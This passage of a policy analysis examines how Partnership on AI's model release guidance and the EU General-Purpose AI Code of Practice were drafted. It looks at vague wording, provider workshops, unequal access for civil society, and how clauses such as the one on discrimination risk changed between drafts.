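Closed models have the shortest lists of guidelines. The October 2023 tool presents closed development as a stage before a possible release, and a short list makes sense for a model that only a few people can use. A year later, Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* used the closed category for models that companies build directly into their own products without releasing them. PAI expected this use to become more common and compared it with recommender systems, which choose what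 people see on social media. The 2024 checklist for closed frontier models still has eight guidelines, none of them on monitoring after deployment, incident reporting or human rights. A closed frontier model that shaped what millions of people read could therefore have fewer guidelines than the start-up's music generator.

The test for a frontier model has a different weakness, because PAI measures models against the state of the art, which keeps advancing. The first company to reach a new level has a frontier model, but a rival that matches it six months later may have only an advanced one, even if both could do the same harm. In that case, the advice against open release would not apply to the rival's model. This would be reasonable if the first release had shown that the new capabilities were manageable, but the test does not require evidence of this.

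Another of the frontier questions is whether the model can execute commands or act directly in the real world. The tool's wording suggests that one "yes" is enough to make a model frontier. In that case, a chatbot that can send emails would be a frontier model, although PAI lists chatbots as advanced. Under the 2024 checklist, a model could be considered frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, which leaves it unclear whether one is enough.

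Regulators have preferred a number that is easier to check. Besides the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites US Executive Order 14110, which set reporting thresholds at 10^26. President Biden issued that order within a week of PAI's release. PAI deliberately avoided treating size alone as a measure of risk, and this was reasonable because a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large chatbot. PAI's advanced type covers such a model. *MAIAM* also objects that capability thresholds define what developers should do but largely leave open who may obtain the capability, a gap that PAI's release types partly fill.

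But a company can't easily dispute a computing total. PAI could have set a computing threshold, counted every model above it as frontier regardless of the provider's opinion, and used its questions only for models below it.

PAI's types at least covered models already in use. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the White House commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. For the eight companies that joined in September, the commitments covered only new models more powerful than the company's own best.

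### Wording that leaves room

Once a provider has its list of practices, the wording of each one determines how much the provider has to do. The phrase "as appropriate" is easy to criticise. For example, under the guidance, the provider of a specialised research model should publish a key ingredient list "as appropriate", and the list "can include" the model's computing power and architecture. A provider that left out both could still say it had followed the guidance.

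"As appropriate" does not appear in any baseline practice for restricted frontier models. PAI used it mainly for specialised models and research releases, where the risks are smaller and the provider may be a small university laboratory. The wording seems meant more to spare small providers paperwork than to make a concession to the largest companies.

PAI's wording gives providers of frontier models discretion. A provider should "establish processes" for human rights assessments, but no practice specifies what it must do if an assessment turns out badly. It should write guidelines on when not to release a model, but PAI doesn't suggest what they should contain. It should address the risks it finds, but may decide how much risk can remain. Two companies could follow all of these practices and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

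The provider of a frontier model may withhold items from the key ingredient list, or findings from external evaluations, if sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm". This exception is necessary because a full account of how testers obtained weapons instructions could help others obtain them. But the provider decides how much risk is sufficient, and it may also want to keep its architecture and training methods from competitors.

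The lists for advanced models do not have this exception, and they also ask providers to disclose details such as architecture and training methodology alongside performance and risks. The corresponding practice for frontier models leaves out both architecture and training methodology, although architecture remains an optional item on the ingredient list. PAI also recommends "an incremental approach" to transparency for frontier models, which is strange for practices that are supposed to exceed the minimum. The public therefore gets less information about the models whose risks are least understood. Fear of misuse or commercial secrecy could explain this, but PAI does not say which arguments persuaded the drafters.

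None of the practices contains a numerical limit. The closest is a rule that data workers should earn more than the local living wage. An outsider who knew what the workers earned and where they worked could check this, but nobody can check whether a company has addressed "identified risks" without knowing which risks it identified. PAI calls for clear thresholds for severe effects on jobs, but leaves providers to set them after consulting experts and affected communities.

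PAI attached no penalty to failing to follow the guidelines either. It described them as a framework for further research and action, not as comprehensive instructions. Providers do not have to register or report to anyone, and there is no procedure for complaints about providers that ignore the guidelines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds a similar gap in the White House and Seoul commitments and in the companies' own safety policies, since laboratories do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum.

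### The case for a flexible text

PAI first defends this approach by arguing that models differ too much for one set of rules. In its advice to the EU, it said that a research release does not need the same protections as a product that could affect millions of people. The White House commitments were not tailored in this way. Wang and colleagues note that companies that mostly did not develop models made the same promise to protect model weights as companies that did, and they recommend commitments aimed at a particular company or layer of the supply chain, which is close to what PAI had done.

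The Partnership on AI also wanted a "living document" because much about the risks was unknown. The tool applies the same idea to individual models. The provider should go through the guidelines again when an update adds a major ability, such as handling video as well as text.

Finally, PAI meant the text to work alongside regulation. Partnership on AI's *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to a US government agency, argues that voluntary frameworks provide benchmarks while policy develops. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU valued PAI's framework partly because it covered models that companies had not yet tied to any use that would clearly trigger regulation.

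These are good reasons to have several lists and to revise them, but weaker reasons to keep the practices within a list vague. Drafters who plan to revise a text can include provisional numbers and correct any bad ones in the next version. If PAI wanted to give legislators benchmarks, precise ones would have been more useful.

Precision also matters for checking compliance. The White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. PAI's practices are more specific, but a scorer would still have to decide what counts as an adequate process or a sufficient risk.

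Loose wording can make agreement easier, though PAI did not give this as a reason for it. PAI's drafters needed people from rival companies and civil society to accept the same text, and "consider" is easier to accept than "stop". A stricter text might have had fewer supporters or never have been published. The compromise is reasonable if later versions become firmer as practices mature, but not if companies can keep citing the vague version indefinitely.

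### What the outsiders added

The best available comparison for PAI's text is OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which sets out practices that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs wrote without PAI. The short text has three aims: to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and collaborate with stakeholders. VentureBeat called the recommendations "rather abstract", noted that nobody could enforce them, and suggested that the companies might be preparing for the EU AI Act through "soft compliance". PAI's text is far less abstract but no easier to enforce.

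Much of PAI's text on safeguards and internal testing had already appeared in the three companies' recommendations, so outsiders can take little credit for it. The companies had recommended terms of use, rate limits, content filtering and approval of applications, all of which reappear in PAI's practices. Both texts include advice to minimise "potential sources of bias in training corpora". PAI's company members did not necessarily insist on the shared wording, since a drafter would naturally start from the existing industry text.

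The White House commitments are a second baseline, because they came three months before PAI's release. Comparing all three texts on four subjects narrows down what might have come from outsiders:

| Subject | Company text, 2022 | White House commitments, July 2023 | PAI Guidance, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | Good working conditions; workers can refuse a task | Nothing specific | Living wage, clear instructions, a right to refuse tasks, a way to report problems |
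| Environment | Nothing | Research on problems such as climate change, but nothing on the models' own impact | Measurement and reporting of energy use and emissions |
| Human rights | A ban on some uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics | Research on discrimination and privacy | Impact assessments before deployment |
| Outside evaluation | Nothing specific | External red-teaming | External red-teaming, access for researchers, independent audits |

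PAI made an existing labour principle much more concrete and included it in all eleven lists. The details may have come more from PAI's staff than from the outsiders on this project, because PAI already had a library of advice on hiring data workers. The assessment of severe job losses is more clearly an addition, though it applies only to restricted frontier models.

Companies had already promised the White House external red-teaming before PAI published anything. PAI added that outside researchers should have enough access, computing resources and time to test a frontier model properly before deployment. Otherwise, a company can invite testers but give them too little time to find problems.

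The guidance's coverage of the environment and human rights is the strongest evidence that the wider process changed the text, since neither the companies' own practices nor their White House promises contained anything similar. When Access Now left PAI in 2020, it had wanted human rights impact assessments, among other things, as well as red lines, which the guidance lacks. No organisation in the Working Group mainly defended rights, so the ACLU's seat on the steering committee may have mattered here, but PAI has not said who proposed the human rights clause.

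The comparison can't prove that outsiders caused any of these changes. The 2022 text was a preliminary statement, written mainly with restricted access in mind and published before ChatGPT. Companies might have added environmental reporting on their own by late 2023. Only one of the three companies behind the earlier text, OpenAI, had someone in PAI's Working Group, so the differences don't show that the same companies changed their minds.

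The additions are also alike in that a company can adopt them without giving up a release. It can measure and publish its emissions and still release the model. A human rights assessment might lead a company to delay a model, but only if the company decides to.

Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, praised the 2022 text as a first step but wanted more people from academia and civil society involved, saying that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the end result. PAI did bring in more people. Whether this made the text more legitimate depends partly on how much of it they could change.

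### What later texts kept

Anthropic published its own frontier safety framework in September 2023, setting out how it would find and manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI published one that December. More companies followed after the Seoul summit of May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Low scores are not surprising, because AI risk management is young and the standard was demanding. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

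Like PAI's guidance, the frameworks cover testing and release decisions, but they go further on release. PAI had only asked companies to write guidelines on when not to release a model. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on their protocols for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model.

Companies scored lower on outside evaluation. None scored above 25% for giving third parties a role in vetting or shaping its evaluation methods, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Most also scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, although this is the first of PAI's guidelines and appears in all of its lists.

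The frameworks are also narrower, concentrating on a few predefined dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Because they are about catastrophic risk, they do not cover data workers' pay, carbon emissions or most human rights questions. When companies wrote alone, they therefore left out the parts of the 2023 PAI Guidance that most plausibly came from outsiders. They may deal with these subjects in other documents, and their commitments in Seoul were specifically about severe risks.

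Companies writing safety frameworks on their own hedge in much the same way as PAI. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Compromise with civil society is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for PAI's soft wording. Either companies prefer it, or the science does not yet support anything firmer, or both.

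The largest change since 2023 is that some of these texts now have legal consequences. Companies that sign the EU Code must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, which PAI's list covered only briefly. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as one. The risk of a fine gives companies a new reason to write vaguely, because a framework that promises little is hard to violate.

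## Holding workshops with model providers

Some wording is vague because drafters do not know how long a safety test takes, or what laboratories already do before a release, and so can hardly specify numbers in a practice. Companies hold most of this knowledge, and a provider workshop lets drafters question their staff. PAI brought civil society groups and academics to the same workshops as the companies. The AI Office met providers separately, and these meetings became one of the most disputed parts of the EU process.

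### What the workshops are for

Drafters hold workshops with model providers to learn what is feasible. Suppose a draft asks providers to give outside testers a month with every new model before release. An engineer can explain whether the model will still be changing during that month, and which tests would fit into a week. Drafters can use these details to fix a clause that companies would otherwise ignore. But they can't easily check a claim that something is impossible, especially if every company in the room would benefit from their believing it. It helps if one company says it already does what another calls impossible.

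Drafters also hope to hear about practices that companies have not published. If several laboratories run the same test before every release, drafters can make it a baseline practice with little added burden for anyone. The resulting rule is realistic, though it may require no more than the leading companies were already doing.

Companies speak more freely when nobody can quote them. The AI Office planned its first provider workshop under "Chatham House rules", which let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024). These rules protect a company from its critics better than from its competitors, who were in the same meeting, so companies still had good reason to keep their most valuable methods to themselves.

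Conveners also want companies to sign, and a company may be more willing to sign a text it helped shape. The European AI Office planned for this from the start. Its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) sets out a process that ends with a meeting at which providers can say whether they expect to use the Code. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, reported on an internal document about one more workshop, planned for the following week, on the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code".

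Companies that know how much a convener wants their signatures can use that as leverage in every meeting before they sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without them, and expected the drafters to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Companies that attend may still not sign. An EU official told Euronews in May 2025 that US companies had been "very proactive" in the process, but Meta, which was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, is not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

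### How the format affects influence

In a joint session, a rights group can answer a company's objection on the spot, and the drafters hear both. The Partnership on AI (PAI) favours this approach, and in its advice to the EU it called a multistakeholder process "essential" for robust governance. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of PAI's work on synthetic media, notes that many of PAI's civil society partners seek to work with industry, partly to improve the technical quality of their own work. It also records frustration with PAI's closeness to industry. In joint sessions, however, company staff may say less in front of people who campaign against their employer.

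Whoever sets the agenda decides which arguments will seem relevant. At a workshop on how to release models safely, someone who thinks companies should not train them will have little chance to argue for that view. A convener can reduce this problem by asking participants for questions in advance, or by letting companies and civil society groups each choose part of the programme.

Groups that did not attend a workshop can respond to it if they receive the minutes before the deadline for comments. The minutes need not name anyone, but they must report more than the topics discussed. A publisher could write a useful reply, for example, to the sentence "two providers said that they could not trace the sources of the datasets they buy".

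Early access to a draft is valuable because the text is still easy to change. After publication, drafters who remove a sentence may have to justify the cut to everyone who liked it. A company that sees the draft a week earlier can have the sentence removed before others know it existed.

The right to speak matters most for follow-up questions. If a company says an audit would expose trade secrets, someone in the room can ask which secrets, and whether an auditor bound by confidentiality would solve the problem. People who have to submit their questions beforehand can't do this. Still, a meeting of several hundred people has to limit speaking time, and a vote on written questions at least keeps the chair from choosing only friendly ones.

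### PAI's joint workshops

The Partnership on AI (PAI) held its first workshop on the guidance on 11 and 12 April 2023, and IBM hosted it. PAI's *Responsible Generative AI. Let's get started* gives the workshop's title as "Protocols for Responsible Innovation of Large-scale Models". PAI invited AI laboratories and experts from civil society and academia, and expected "dozens" to attend. Both announcements came before the event, but PAI's *Annual Report 2023* confirms that it held a workshop that month to begin developing the guidance.

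PAI's accounts do not include an attendee list, agenda or minutes, so readers cannot tell how many of the experts worked for companies, or whether a laboratory rejected an idea that never reached the draft. As host, IBM may only have provided the rooms, but it also had a seat on the steering committee whose deliberations had led to the workshop.

The committee's influence is clearer in the choice of subject. PAI decided to begin with deployment, reasoning that how companies release models affects how they spread and what harm they do. The steps it wanted to consider ran from testing before release to "the possibility of halting deployment". PAI mentioned public calls for a voluntary pause on training when it announced the workshop, but a participant who favoured a pause would first have had to argue that the workshop was about the wrong stage. PAI could defend this choice because it needed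 a subject on which laboratories and their critics might agree, and a pause was unlikely to be one.

The record for summer 2023 is thinner. In July the Partnership on AI thanked the "many who have attended working groups", without giving names, dates or the number of meetings. PAI had scheduled a forum on 27 and 28 June for all its partners to try to agree on key terms and priorities for generative AI. Its board planned a session with members of the international community on 12 and 13 July. PAI later said that in July the board had consulted experts in fields including civil rights, labour and media about transparency and accountability, in support of the protocols. These experts could have supplied the perspectives on rights and labour that the Working Group lacked. PAI has not said what they advised or what it did with the advice.

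At a forum in 2023, the Partnership on AI (PAI) set aside an afternoon for invitation-only "closed-door working sessions". One was called "Advancing Adoption of Shared Protocols for Large-scale AI Model Safety", which suggests that PAI was already thinking about how to get companies to use the protocols as well as what to put in them. The forum's programme lists a meeting on the same afternoon about AI and shared prosperity, PAI's project on workers and the economy. If the two ran at the same time, an organisation with only one person at the forum had to choose between them.

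A later workshop is better documented in public sources. On 11 April 2024, the Partnership on AI (PAI) and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, brought together 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society to discuss open models. PAI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* names the opening speaker as Bertram Lee of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US agency to which PAI had sent its submission on open models.

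PAI also published the two questions it had set. The first was how to reduce harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility". The second was which companies, from the original developer to the builder of the final application, were best placed to deal with each risk. This question led towards the wider scope of the 2024 edition, which includes practices for companies that adapt or host models.

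In its first question, PAI assumed that open models should remain accessible, although its own guidance had been more cautious about frontier models. Anyone at the workshop who thought that some weights should stay private would have struggled to answer the question. PAI made this assumption because research had not yet found that open models were significantly riskier than closed ones. It acknowledged, however, that open models might make it easier to create sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

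GitHub, which co-hosted the workshop, had a stake in its outcome. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) counts some 1.6 million repositories of AI components on GitHub and presents the workshop as part of the company's support for open source. PAI thanked GitHub for "insights that helped shape the discussions". A co-host that depends on open software would naturally prefer a question about making openness safer to one about limiting it. But GitHub also knows how developers share and modify models, which was useful for a workshop about hosts and adapters.

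The discussion at least led to a public document, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which sets out ways for companies at different points in the chain to reduce risks and discusses the obstacles to putting them into practice. PAI had intended to publish detailed takeaways before the Seoul summit in May, but the report came out on 11 July. Outsiders could then read the ideas and object to them before PAI expanded its guidance in November. They had no such opportunity after the IBM workshop, because the next substantial text was the guidance, six months later.

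### Two tracks in the EU process

The AI Office announced separate meetings for providers in its call for participants, before it had appointed anyone to write the Code. Everyone could join the four working groups and comment on each draft, but providers would also have their own workshops with the chairs in every round. To qualify, they had to assess whether they met the legal definition of a provider and supply evidence.

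Only organisations that made a suitable model could apply. A non-profit laboratory with such a model could have applied, but companies that merely built products on other firms' models could not. The rule therefore excluded many European businesses, as well as every organisation whose only concern was the models' effect on other people.

Some differences between the two tracks appear in the Commission's publications. Participants described others in interviews with Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

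| | Model providers | Other participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30 organisations, including 15 US companies | About 350 organisations | Corporate Europe Observatory, citing a reported list |
| First working session with the chairs | 23 October 2024, before the first draft | Week of 18 November 2024, after the first draft | European Commission |
| Access to the chairs | Dedicated workshops, as well as working groups | Working groups | European AI Office |
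| Questions in meetings | Direct discussion, guided by the chairs | Submitted beforehand, with the ten most popular usually considered | European Commission for providers; Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews for others |
| Minutes of provider workshops | Present at the workshops | Promised by the AI Office, but reportedly not received | European AI Office for the promise; Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews for the outcome |

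The order of the meetings alone gave providers an advantage. They met the chairs three weeks before the first draft. The Commission named that workshop and a public consultation as the draft's two foundations, in a notice reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Other groups could answer the consultation in writing, but they could not discuss their answers with the drafters until there was a draft.

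In later rounds, providers spoke to the chairs last. In the timetable on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, working groups discussed the second draft in the week of 13 January 2025, and providers had their workshops the week after. The third draft followed the same order, in the weeks of 17 and 24 March. Providers could attend the working groups, hear what rights groups and publishers wanted, and reply to the chairs a week later without those groups present. This order may have been chosen only for convenience. It also helped the other groups, because chairs could ask companies about objections raised in the working groups. But the people who had raised those objections were not there to assess the companies' answers.

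Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, told the investigators that the working groups had no chat function. Participants could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. They submitted questions beforehand on Slido, where others could upvote them. Sources said that the organisers sometimes sidestepped controversial questions, so even a popular one might not get an answer.

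The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) makes the process sound more open. It reports that participants in the November meetings could give "verbal feedback", put questions to the chairs and answer polls. Both accounts can be true, since participants could apply for a speaking slot and those without one remained muted. According to the campaigners, though, the deadline to apply sometimes passed before the organisers had sent out the document under discussion, so organisations had to ask to speak about a text they had not read.

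Participants could also write to the chairs, who received 354 submissions on the first draft. Written comments let a small organisation make a detailed case without competing for votes, but they don't let it correct a misunderstanding or find out that a company has disputed its case. The AI Office told participants to look for "common ground among diverse perspectives". They had little opportunity to do so because they could not chat and did not have a full list of who else was present, so in practice the chairs had to find common ground for them.

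The dispute over minutes is easier to assess, because the Commission's statements changed over time. In July 2024 the AI Office promised to make minutes of the provider workshops available to all participants. By October it was promising "high-level" minutes. On 19 December, eight weeks after the first workshop, the Commission wrote that minutes had been taken and that participants "will" receive them, which suggests that participants did not yet have them, although two drafts of the code were already out. The investigators' sources said in spring 2025 that they had still not received the minutes. The interviews are therefore consistent with the Commission's wording, at least for the first two months.

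High-level minutes under the Chatham House rule would not have revealed which company said what, but they might have shown which measures providers considered unworkable, which was what other participants most needed to know. For its next AI code, on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission did publish the minutes of the first working group meetings, along with a list of participants.

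The schedule was tight for everyone but harder on small organisations. In January the five working group meetings, including two for transparency and copyright, took place on five consecutive days, and the AI Office paid nobody to attend. A large company could send different people to each working group, while an organisation with one specialist might lose a week to meetings and then have to write its comments. Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft, over Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third. The third draft arrived about three weeks late and, according to the campaigners, without warning. The European Writers Council complained privately to Commissioner Virkkunen of a "rushed procedure".

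Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the European Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream companies to additional workshops, for "even more targeted interactions". Van der Geest said civil society got only one, where the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. By then, providers had reached their fourth round of workshops. A civil society workshop in October would have taken the chairs about the same time, and the groups could have influenced the structure of the Code as well as its details.

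### Private meetings with a chair

Model providers could also reach the drafters outside the workshops. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, kept a public log of his meetings outside the official sessions. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025, including conference talks. At least nine are meetings with companies that develop models: two with OpenAI and one each with Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney.

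Copyright holders also had access. Peukert met the German news agency dpa twice, and Getty Images, an association of music publishers and an association of scientific publishers once each. He also discussed drafts with copyright scholars and with the Open Future Foundation, a non-profit. Most of the copyright holders he met were businesses or their associations. The European Writers Council, which had complained about the procedure, is not among the organisations named.

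A log like this takes little effort to keep and shows things that minutes can't, such as how often one company met the same drafter. It would be more useful if all 13 chairs and vice-chairs had to keep one. Peukert's covers only his own meetings on copyright, so it doesn't show whether the systemic-risk chapter's drafters met companies more or less often than he did.

### The case for meeting providers separately

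The AI Office justified the provider workshops by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". Providers must carry out the Code's measures, and the Office can fine them under the AI Act. Article 56 also gives providers a larger role in drafting than other groups, which permits the Office to consult them more closely. It does not require private meetings and would also have permitted joint ones.

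A better argument is that if the working groups took the most popular questions first, technical questions from a few companies would rarely have reached the top. This gives some support to Google's complaint about being outnumbered. Some critics on the industry side went further. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although the AI Office had appointed the chairs as independent experts.

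Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given model providers direct access in return. This is a fair description of the bargain as the AI Office announced it, but the bargain also included a promise of minutes, which would give other participants some view of the meetings they could not attend. If the minutes did not arrive, civil society groups got less than the compromise offered.

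The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier says in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, in which it offered providers workshops "in addition to" the channels open to everyone. Regnier could more plausibly have argued that different treatment was justified.

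The argument for meeting providers separately is strongest early in the process, when drafters need technical facts and providers might not discuss their methods in front of critics. By the third draft, the main disputes were about how much to ask of providers, who had their own interests in the answer as well as expertise. The AI Office could have held the first round of workshops separately and later ones jointly, but it held all four separately.

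### Reporters Without Borders walks out

On 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft, Reporters Without Borders left the process. The press freedom organisation cited "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. According to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025), the organisation's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the Code contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information, and added, "We have not been heard".

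The two complaints are separate, because a group can have a fair hearing and still lose the argument. Drafters may have understood the organisation's case and decided that disinformation belonged in other EU laws. The format made it difficult for Reporters Without Borders to know whether this had happened, because the organisation could not hear what companies told the chairs about disinformation and had no minutes to read.

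By then, the organisation had fairly little to lose by leaving. The deadline for written comments on the third draft had passed three days earlier, and no further public draft was due. The organisation gave up whatever influence it might have had in the remaining meetings, but it gained publicity at a time when the Commission wanted the Code to look widely supported. It also ensured that nobody could count it among the groups that had accepted the result.

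*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, calls the final text a significant step forward but criticises the "closed-doors process conducted with industry". It also asks the Commission to work with civil society and academics when it updates the Code. WITNESS had already worked with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in PAI's project on synthetic media. It objected to meetings that excluded groups like itself, and including it in the next round would partly address that objection.

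### Who saw the final text first

After the comments closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version for more than three months without publishing another draft. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had met bilaterally with a few leading US companies and given them "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until earlier that year. Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a policy institute that had also been in PAI's Working Group. Both were well placed to hear about such meetings, but they were writing an opinion article against the companies' lobbying and named neither the companies nor a source.

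Other records support parts of the story. According to the internal document Kroet saw in late June, companies were to discuss the final Code the following week, while the public did not get the text until 10 July. Peukert's log shows that he discussed the "final version" with the German government on 25 June and with the Italian and Finnish governments two days later. So he was discussing a version he considered final with people outside the drafting group at least two weeks before publication. The log lists no such meeting with a named company, but this does little to refute the allegation, which was about the Commission, not one of the copyright chairs.

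The harm from early access depends on whether the text could still change. A company deciding whether to sign needs time to read the Code, and seeing a finished text a few days early would have been little more than a convenience. If the drafters were still making changes, the same companies could have offered to sign in exchange for new wording while everyone else had no text to comment on. The public can see what changed between the third draft and the final text, but not who asked for the changes.

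## Handling comments and redrafting

Some requests that companies and civil society groups made during the drafting of the EU Code have become public. Readers can use them, together with the published drafts, to trace several clauses from November 2024 to July 2025. PAI published two editions of its guidance about a year apart but disclosed far less about what happened in between.

### How to trace a change

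The method for tracing the influence of comments is to compare one clause's wording across every version and note who had asked for each change before it was made. The last step is to look for other causes, such as a legal limit or a general effort to shorten the text. Readers have to match clauses by subject because the numbering changes between drafts. The check on third-party datasets was sub-measure 3.2 in the first draft, Measure 2.3 in the second and Measure I.2.4 in the third.

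The requests are harder to find because most submissions are not public. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Some participants published their own. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) announced that it had told the AI Office of "significant concerns" about the third draft's treatment of transparency and fundamental rights. The public knows about Google's and Microsoft's papers only because campaigners obtained them.

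The chairs explained many of their changes in boxes beside the text. These are useful, but in them the chairs usually credit "stakeholders" without saying which kind. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs also warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached yet. They had published the first draft only five weeks earlier, so an unchanged clause was not necessarily one they had considered and decided to keep.

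The third draft was also shorter overall. The chairs cut the number of commitments from 21 to 18 and removed all the "key performance indicators", some of which included checkable numbers. One indicator would have given outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The chairs thought companies could meet some of the indicators without serving their purpose, and said some stakeholders had wrongly read them as compulsory. A clause that got shorter in March 2025 may therefore have been trimmed as part of this wider cut.

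| Clause | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | On the compulsory list | Assessed only if foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Considered by every provider, which then decides whether the risk is systemic |
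| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable" checks before signing a contract | Assurances from the supplier, and samples of the data if these fall short | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the data's collector obeyed websites' instructions | No measure |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required in some form | Required for risks that may exceed those of existing models, or that the provider lacks the expertise to assess | Required for all identified risks, unless a comparable model is already safely on the market | Required, with exceptions for comparable models and failed searches for an evaluator |

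### Discrimination leaves the compulsory list

The first draft named large-scale illegal discrimination among its systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the second draft, the chairs kept it on the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess. They were thinking of models that make important decisions about large numbers of people, or that pass a discriminatory pattern on to many products at once.

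Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to be reclassified as an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had worded this request identically in their confidential papers to EU governments, and concluded that they had coordinated their positions. The companies could also have copied the wording from a trade association, which would be a more ordinary form of coordination.

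In the third draft, four risks remained compulsory: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. "Risk to non-discrimination" became an example in a separate list of risks "for potential consideration". Providers had to select that risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Commissioner Virkkunen of their "great concern".

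Taking discrimination off the compulsory list also meant that companies would not have to state what level of it they considered unacceptable. The third draft asked companies to set measurable levels for each compulsory risk, including at least one they would consider unacceptable. The second draft had asked for an unacceptable level for every risk a company identified.

The chairs explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most capable models, and that other risks, though serious, were better dealt with under data protection law, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act's rules on finished systems. The AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, whereas a much weaker model can also reject job applicants because of their sex. The AI Office had noted in the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines, so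 doubts about the list predated the third draft.

But the same definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights and a model's reach. A bias in one model that thousands of companies use to screen applicants could do more damage than the same bias in a thousand separate programs, because the companies would all wrongly reject the same applicants. The chairs had made a similar argument in December. They could have kept the risk but limited it to such cases.

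The companies asked for this change and got it at the next opportunity, the clearest match between a request and a revision in the three clauses. The legal argument was good enough that the chairs might have made the change anyway, but it probably helped that two of the largest providers were making the argument to governments while the Commission was promising not to add burdens.

Another change in the same list attracted less attention. In the second draft, the risk of manipulation included "large-scale election interference" and campaigns that distort public debate. In the third, the chairs rewrote it to focus on the manipulation of individuals, mainly through long conversations, with fraud as one example. They moved risks to democratic processes and risks from false content to the optional list. This may help explain why Reporters Without Borders left three weeks later.

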